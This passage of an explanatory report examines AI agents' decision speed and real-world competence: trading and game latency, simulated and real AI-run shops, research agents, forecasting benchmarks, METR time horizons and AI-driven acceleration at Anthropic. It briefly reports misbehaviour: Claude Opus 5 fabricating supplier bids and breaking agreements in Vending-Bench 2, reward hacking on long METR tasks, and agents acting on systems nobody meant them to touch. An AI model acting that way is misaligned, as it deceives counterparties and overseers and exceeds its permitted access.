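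*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off with Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Each pair of models played 40 matches of the fighting game Street Fighter. The models also competed for brief trading opportunities in a simulated stock market, where faster models got better prices. The table shows models that store each weight in 8 bits.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Time per decision | Result |
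|---|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 142 ms | Rating −1.25 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 222 ms | Rating 2.19 |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 394 ms | Rating −0.44 |
| Trading | 7 billion | 394 ms | 12.9% loss |
| Trading | 14 billion | 801 ms | 23.1% gain |

In Street Fighter, the 3-billion-parameter model beat the larger one because it acted sooner. The smallest model was the fastest but chose its moves too badly to benefit. In trading, the 14-billion-parameter model made money, while a model half its size and twice as fast lost money because its speed couldn't make up for bad trades.

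The researchers also sped up the models by storing some of their weights in 4 bits each, which makes calculations faster but less accurate. Compressing 20% of the layers in the 14-billion-parameter model this way raised its trading gain to 26.5%. At 40% of layers, the gain fell to 12.9%, and at 60% the model was useless. In Street Fighter, responding in less than about 200 milliseconds couldn't help, because the game takes that long to carry out an action.

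The trading result covers only two shares on one day, 5 August 2024, when markets around the world fell sharply, so the size of the gains means very little. These models are also too slow for real high-frequency trading, which requires decisions within microseconds, according to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents. A model that writes 750 tokens a second needs over 1,300 microseconds to write one token.

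Action games pose a similar problem. Some take 60 inputs a second, so a model that writes 54 tokens a second can't produce even one token per input. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (2024) finds that language models alone can't keep up with this rate. Developers often use a simple specialised program for fast reactions and the language model for strategy. *Agentic Trading* describes the same division in finance, where a fast system makes routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower model. The combined system is limited by how well it recognises difficult cases, which it must also do quickly.

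### Do models know how much time has passed?

An agent has to know how long it has already thought to decide whether to keep thinking. A language model has no internal clock. It does no computation between messages, so it can't tell whether a user replied after ten seconds or ten days unless the text includes the time. While writing, it could estimate the elapsed time from the number of tokens it has produced, but only if it knows its own speed. It can't infer that speed from the text, because a standard service and a much faster one can produce identical text.

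Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to write. The prompt explained that the same model had written both at a constant speed. The models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time, and at least 93% of the time when the prompt included the token counts. This shows that they connect longer text with more time, which is a much weaker ability than sensing how much time is passing.

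The models differed much more when the researchers gave them token counts along with timestamps that showed the longer reply as the quicker one. Two reasoning models correctly relied on the timestamps in 94% and 99% of cases. The other four were right in at most 49% of cases, and one of them in only 13%. Reasoning models can evidently use timestamps if their harness provides them.

Wang and colleagues also report that models gave shorter answers, without losing accuracy, when users said they were in a hurry. This may only mean that the models follow a request to be brief. Wen and colleagues found that telling DeepSeek-R1 about its token limit changed the length of its reasoning only slightly. When they cut the reasoning off at the limit, the agent usually did nothing.

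### Do militaries gain an advantage in decision speed?

Military planners often describe a decision as a cycle of observing, making sense of the observations, deciding and acting. Language models can speed up the reading and writing in this cycle, such as summarising reports, translating intercepted messages and drafting plans. They can't shorten the wait for a satellite to pass overhead or a ship to arrive, and an ally may still want a day to think.

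Payne notes that the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 contain 260,000 words spoken over 43 hours. At 54 tokens a second, a model could write that much in under two hours. But the crisis lasted 13 days, or 312 hours, and most of that time went on other things, including waiting for Moscow to respond. By Amdahl's law, removing the 43 hours of meetings entirely would have made the crisis only about 1.16 times as fast.

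A faster decision might also have been worse. Many advisers first favoured an air strike on Cuba, and the days of discussion gave them time to settle on a naval blockade. Deciding sooner helps a military only if the decision is about as good, and the wargames give little reason to assume it would be.

Speed helps most clearly when a situation changes within seconds, as when a missile approaches a ship. But language models are too slow for that, and navies have used specialised automatic guns for decades. Language models seem more useful for work that takes a staff hours or days, such as planning supplies or comparing several courses of action. Payne's models had no speed advantage over each other, and nobody measured whether deciding sooner helped a side in the wargames, so the military advantage of speed remains an assumption.

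Speed can also spread an error before anyone notices it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A model that turned such a warning into a polished plan for retaliation within a minute would make the mistake harder to catch, especially if officers had learned to trust the model. The accidents in Payne's games show a related danger. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and in two games the war ended before anyone could explain. Real governments can telephone each other, but a call takes minutes, which is too slow if automated systems on both sides respond within seconds.

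Competition makes it harder to keep a deliberate pause. If one side decides faster, the other has less time to work out what is happening and may feel it has to automate too. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over it. A government could therefore see the loss of human control as an advantage in bargaining, even though it would leave nobody in Petrov's position to stop a false alarm.

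## Does strategic skill in tests carry over to the real world?

Nobody can check a wargame against a real nuclear crisis, but researchers can compare a simulated shop with a real one. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has set up both. Running a small shop is a modest test of strategic competence. The manager has to buy stock before knowing what will sell, deal with suppliers and customers who have their own interests, and often wait weeks to learn whether a decision worked.

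### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a language model agent in charge of a simulated vending machine, with $500 to start and a daily fee of $2. The agent emails wholesalers, orders stock and sets prices. It instructs a second agent, which fills the machine and collects the cash. Simulated customers buy according to a formula based on price, variety, weather and the day of the week. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the value of the cash and stock left at the end.

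Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. One person, who hadn't seen the task before, finished with $844 after five hours. But the person got through only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini kept selling until day 86 on average, so the person earned slightly more per day than o3-mini.

The models weren't much faster at the job either. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours. If the longest run, which covered 222 simulated days, also took that long, the model worked roughly two to three times as fast as the person.

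Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually after a small mistake about a delivery. The agent got an email with the expected arrival date, tried to stock the machine that morning before the goods had come, and got an error. A person would have checked again later. In one run, Sonnet instead announced that the business had closed. When it then noticed that the simulation was still charging the $2 fee, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. In its worst run, o3-mini described the tools it meant to use, without using them, for about 1,300 messages.

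### The same job in a real office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, and the shop lost money. It consisted of a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products and prices, while staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

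Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but bad at profiting from them. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

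The simulation and the shop used different versions of Claude, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, many of the shop's losses came from customers arguing, pleading and inventing stories, which the simulation left out. Its customers respond only to the price and the selection.

Claudius did better in a second phase, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, according to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025). It opened machines in New York and London and eventually had very few loss-making weeks. Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools together, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple rule that Claudius had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them.

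Giving Claudius a boss helped less. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the new agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

Customers could still fool the improved version. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until a staff member told them that a 1958 American law forbids this. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested changing this to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive and announced that Mihir now had the job. Anthropic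 also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal. Futurism reports that the agents there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Claudius had difficult customers, and an ordinary office might have been easier. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines, all in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). People who work there know language models unusually well, and many of them were trying to make this one fail. Anthropic also notes that by the second phase its staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have improved the results without any change in the agent.

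### Newer models in both settings

The current version of the simulation is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 led the ranking in July 2026 with an average closing balance of $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs, which designed the test, estimates a strong human strategy could reach. But this human figure is only an estimate, and the only person in the original study was a beginner who had five hours.

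Some of Opus 5's tactics would be risky in a real business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The score is based only on the year-end bank balance, but a real shop that behaved like this could lose its customers or end up in court. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, behaved more honestly and earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 also did worse on an unrelated test, so honesty may not be why it earned less.

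Since April 2026, Andon Labs has also had a real shop on one of San Francisco's more upmarket streets. An agent called Luna runs it with a $100,000 budget and a monthly rent of $7,500. In May, Luna was using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and managing two sales assistants, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). It had found contractors, organised the renovation and interviewed the staff. But mistakes in the work schedule closed the shop for several days. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale.

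The shop had lost about $13,000 when the first reports appeared, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written the relevant policy but forgotten it and needed a reminder. A September account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

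New shops often lose money in their first months under human managers too, and the rent alone is about $250 a day. It's hard to say how much of the loss Luna caused without comparing it to a human manager with the same budget and premises. The closed days and the forgotten policy are clearer evidence of poor management, because a competent manager would rarely make either mistake.

### Research without an answer key

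A research project also requires judgement about what to try next and when to give up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model has learned to handle. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use and an additional budget for experiments. It wrote a paper on each, which the original authors reviewed as they would a conference submission.

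The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most of them expected the agents to get stuck on such problems. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main error of judgement was dropping good ideas too quickly. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. The agents then tested these on small or artificial data sets, treated weak negative results as final and moved on to something less interesting. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of method it had been looking for couldn't exist. Viet Nguyen,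 one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

The agents also made poor use of criticism. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections the original authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

More speed wouldn't have helped, since both agents spent less than half of their $3,000 and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried the second question in OpenAI's own harness, used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found better data than Opus did, but its paper had most of the same faults.

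Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail. If agents could write an acceptable paper for 30% of such questions, the median estimate in the survey, they would still fail on both of two questions about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The detailed record of each project is therefore more informative than the two rejections, because it shows how the agents spent their time and money.

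### Predicting real events

Forecasting tests judgement about the real world. As with unsolved mathematical problems, the answers can't be in any training text, because the events haven't happened yet. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

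ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and similar platforms. It scores both groups of forecasters on an index where higher is better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that on 13 April 2026 the superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems have probably caught up since then, and one, from the company Cassi, now ranks above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

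"Parity" here means that any difference between the two groups is too small for the benchmark to detect. Lightning Rod, which makes AI forecasting systems, describes one ranking in which the superforecasters are still first overall with a score of 69.3, but several AI systems fall within the superforecasters' confidence interval.

The human comparison group is also a weak point. The superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and AI systems now answer different ones, so the result depends on how well the benchmark adjusts for question difficulty. This objection is fair, although it comes from Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, which has an obvious interest in the outcome.

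The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same events. In its spring 2026 tournament of 173 bots and 297 questions, Metaculus found that professional forecasters still narrowly beat the bots. The top ten bots scored between 13.2 and 18.9, but the confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide, so the order of these bots may be mostly due to chance.

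Metaculus also holds a seasonal cup with about fifty questions. In one 2026 cup, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Luck matters a lot with so few questions, so even winning one cup would be weak evidence that an AI forecasts better than the best people.

Good forecasting is only part of strategic competence. Predicting whether a law will pass doesn't require negotiating with legislators, and the forecast doesn't usually change the vote. A model could estimate demand for soft drinks very well and still let a customer talk it into giving them away. In Payne's wargames, models often wrote a perceptive analysis and then failed to act on it.

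### Whole projects and single documents

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures whether agents can do paid work from start to finish. Its 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, came from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and has a clear brief and a price. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200.

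Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026, the best rate was 16.1%, or about 39 projects, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

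GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, uses smaller tasks, and the result is usually a single document such as a report or a spreadsheet. The model gets the instructions and the necessary files. GDPval is a good test of whether a model can do a particular piece of professional work, because experts can compare its document directly with one by a person. A freelance project often has several parts that must fit together, and one unusable file can make the whole delivery worthless. If a project has ten parts and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the project only 35% of the time. A model can therefore do very well on GDPval and still fail most RLI projects.

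Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness, but find the tasks too well defined to show that AI could replace a profession. Much of the strategic work is deciding what the client needs, and somebody has already done that by the time a freelancer has a written brief and an agreed price.

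### Why do agents do worse outside tests?

A poor harness explains much of what went wrong in the office shop. Claudius did much better once it could always see what it had paid for an item and had to check prices before quoting them. But changing the harness had little effect on the research papers. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness after their trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single result, and none of them seemed to fix the basic problems.

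Weak memory is a more complicated explanation, because the agents had plenty of room to store information but often failed to look it up at the right moment. In Vending-Bench, the day an agent's memory filled up was only weakly correlated with the day it stopped selling (0.17 across nine models). In a separate experiment with one small model, agents that could see more of their history did worse. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never read it. Luna had written down its policy but didn't recall it when it mattered.

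Missing context probably matters less than people assume. An agent can't walk around its shop, so Luna has to ask its staff for photographs. But Claudius often had the information it needed. One customer told it that the drink it sold for $3 was free in the staff fridge next to its own, but it didn't change the price.

Feedback also arrives late. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of AI vending businesses, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. A shop that needs a month to find out whether a product sells gets twelve results a year, while an agent repairing a program whose tests take a minute gets twelve in twelve minutes. A faster model would not shorten the shop's wait. Delay can't be the whole explanation, though, since Claudius heard immediately that its discounts made no sense and still went back to them.

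The explanation that fits the widest range of results is that developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. The research agents succeeded at engineering, where code either runs or crashes, but failed at judging which idea deserved more work. Forecasting also fits, because every question eventually gets a definite answer and AI is close to the best human forecasters. Anthropic suspects a related cause in its own shop, where training that rewards Claude for being helpful may have made it too willing to give away stock. But none of these studies changed a model's training to see whether its judgement improved, so this explanation remains an inference.

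### Is the gap closing?

There is a strong case that it is. Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year, and the best RLI result rose more than sixfold in nine months. Progress also seems to be broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of how well models did over 6,000 text-based tasks. The results showed continuous improvement across many kinds of task and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This counts against the idea that models improve only at what developers can check automatically, although the study left out work that a language model can't do as text.

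Real-world tests also lag behind the models. A trial in an office or a shop takes months, and the developer has often released a better model by the time the results appear, as happened with METR's first trial of programmers. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had already released Opus 5 when their paper came out in August. The founders of Luna's shop plan to switch to new models as they appear. One of them, Lukas Petersson, says in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that it is "really feasible" that a model will become good enough to make a profit. Agents also don't act only in tests and demonstrations. In several incidents in 2026, they pursued goals over many steps on real computer systems that nobody had meant them to touch.

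But some weaknesses have persisted across models. Claudius was still too eager to please after two upgrades, and GPT-5.6 Sol made much the same research mistakes as Opus 4.8. To test whether the gap is only a lag, someone would have to run the same new model in the simulation and in a real shop at the same time, and give a human manager the same budget for a shop nearby.

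## What evidence suggests that machine reasoning will soon outpace human thinking?

If agents run shops badly only because the trials used older models, the trend in what models can do should show when agents will get better at it. Forecasters mostly cite METR's findings that models complete longer and longer tasks and that Anthropic seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Both findings are good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but neither measures how fast a model thinks.

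### How METR measures a time horizon

A fixed set of tasks stops being useful once models can do nearly all of them, so METR looked for a scale that covers easy and hard tasks alike. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it proposed using the time a skilled person needs. METR finds a model's time horizon in four steps:

1. People with the right expertise do the tasks while METR times them. A review on the blog emptysqua.re describes 170 tasks that took between a couple of seconds and eight hours, with extra pay for speed or success.
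2. METR sets the length of each task at the geometric mean of the successful times and leaves out people who failed. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, it counts as a four-hour task.
3. The model tries each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it gives 80%.

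The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR first published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A logistic curve through these two values has a slope k of about 0.58. On that curve, the model completes 43% of tasks that take a person eight hours, and its success rate reaches 90% only for tasks that take a person about seven minutes. The five-hour figure is therefore of little use to someone who needs reliable results. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the ratio between them isn't shrinking.

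### Whose sixteen hours?

A model with a 16-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The model's own working time doesn't affect the horizon. A model that writes 100,000 tokens for such a task at 54 tokens a second finishes in 31 minutes, but a model that needs three days has the same horizon if it succeeds equally often.

A fair speed comparison also has to include the time spent on failed attempts and checking. Suppose the first model's attempts are independent and half of them succeed. If a person can check each one in an hour, a correct result takes about three hours on average, so the model is five times as fast as the person. If checking takes as long as the person would need to do the task, a correct result takes 33 hours and the model is only half as fast. The model could have a 16-hour horizon in either case, so the horizon alone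 doesn't show whether it is faster than a person.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers over a hundred tasks, all in software. METR (2026) reported in a January note on the measure's limits that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. By that ratio, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes in visual computer use. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

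### How quickly is the horizon growing?

METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and said that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* puts the doubling time for the faster trend at about 3.5 months. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. According to Metavert, METR's current fit gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

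The last two columns of the table follow from the doubling times, counting a working month as 167 hours.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original paper | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 24 months |
| METR, corrected fit | Since 2023 | 129 days | 7 times | 14 months |
| foxphilip | Since 2024 | 3.5 months | 11 times | 12 months |
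| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from where each trend starts. A later start fits recent models better but includes fewer of them, so one impressive release can change the result a great deal. For example, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview to calculate that the horizon might start to double every month, though it describes the calculation as naive. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow 4,096-fold within a year to about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

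foxphilip argues that policymakers should watch the slope and not worry about whether the best model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. At a doubling time of 129 days, that difference is worth less than two months of progress, so the advice is sensible as long as METR can still measure the newest models.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's current tasks are too easy for the best models, so it considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In June 2026, it published three 50% horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours) but didn't consider them robust. The lowest would put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, while the highest would mean it can do half of the tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

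The shape of the curve helps explain how one model can have such different horizons. At the steepness implied by Opus 4.5's results, a horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to completing 45% of 16-hour tasks, a horizon of 71 hours to 71%, and a horizon of 270 hours to 84%. A 24-fold difference in the horizon therefore requires less than a doubling of the success rate on the longest tasks, and METR has few tasks of that length.

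It matters a lot, then, which successes METR accepts as genuine. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. Some models can earn a passing score without properly doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Metavert also reports that METR has no time horizon for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in the second half of 2026.

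### From longer tasks to faster thinking

In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that many readers had taken METR's paper as proof that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within five years. The article describes AGI as AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* makes the same inference more carefully. Its author calculates that time horizons are now growing tenfold each year and expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but still thinks the trend suggests a median of three years until AGI.

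METR measured how often models completed certain software tasks. The horizon may well keep doubling, but that is an extrapolation. It is also an assumption that models with a long enough horizon in software will be able to do every other kind of work, and the results for the screen and coffee tasks are evidence against it.

This argument doesn't concern speed, so the claim that models will soon think faster than people needs another assumption. The 50% horizon rose from around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but over roughly the same period the normal writing speed of leading models stayed close to 50 tokens a second. Still, a model that can do a task that takes a person 16 hours will often finish it sooner, so a longer horizon probably increases the number of jobs on which AI is faster. To find out how many, researchers would have to publish the models' times and the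 time spent checking their work alongside the human times.

News headlines can cause a similar confusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models are advancing twice as fast as before, but this refers to how quickly their capabilities are improving, not how quickly they answer.

### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

The claim that AI already speeds up AI research started with AI companies' own figures. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

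Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. He uses a standard formula from economics in which output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to the power of its share of the researcher's time. If a researcher used to spend half the time coding and the rest of the work hasn't sped up, eight times as much code gives

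8^0.5 = 2.83 times as much research

AI may also write longer code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers produced roughly 1.83 times as much code on tasks with AI, although that estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this leaves 4.4 times as much code. In a version of the model that separates important from unimportant code, researchers get 1.84 to 2.08 times as much done. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and he concedes that researchers may write a lot of code simply because it has become fun.

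A company doesn't speed up as much as its researchers do, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed-up from labour counts with an exponent of 0.55:

2.83^0.55 = 1.77

By this rule, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive before the company's progress doubled.

Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up its work rose during the year but stayed below a doubling. In April, the company said the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the September system card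 for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

Outsiders had reason to doubt the August wording. METR read the private version of the risk report and calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress had sped up 1.97-fold. Anthropic also wrote in that version that the speedup had plausibly passed twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

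Anthropic's automation index measures how much of the research Claude "leads". Patel, whose forecast appears below, quotes figures of under 1% for February and more than 26% for August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. By Amdahl's law, eliminating 26% of the work would make the research only 1.35 times as fast, so the index could rise steeply while the pace increased only modestly.

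Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true, the company would be almost four times as fast under Greenblatt's rule.

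### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. They took no payment except free tokens. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models.

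METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

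Including unreleased models raised the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card, which left out the newest models, was 1.7. Including them also makes a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When the analysis included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less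 tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

The comparison also depends on whether Anthropic's earlier pace was typical. If the company progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, an ordinary year afterwards would look like an acceleration. For example, if the old pace was a quarter below normal, a measured pace of 1.9 times the old one would be about 1.4 times the normal pace.

Most of METR's team settled on a factor of about two for well-specified tasks, partly because of evidence they couldn't publish. They said a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them, and some members disagreed.

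METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. If that's right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, close to the 1.77 from Kwa's calculation. Both numbers rest on rough assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

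AI mostly helps by making experiments easier to set up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more of them. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". People still do much of the thinking, so the faster pace of research isn't evidence that a model reasons faster than the researcher using it.

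Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up. This concern is reasonable, but the cuts mean that almost nobody can check a figure of great public importance. METR also disclosed that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

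### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

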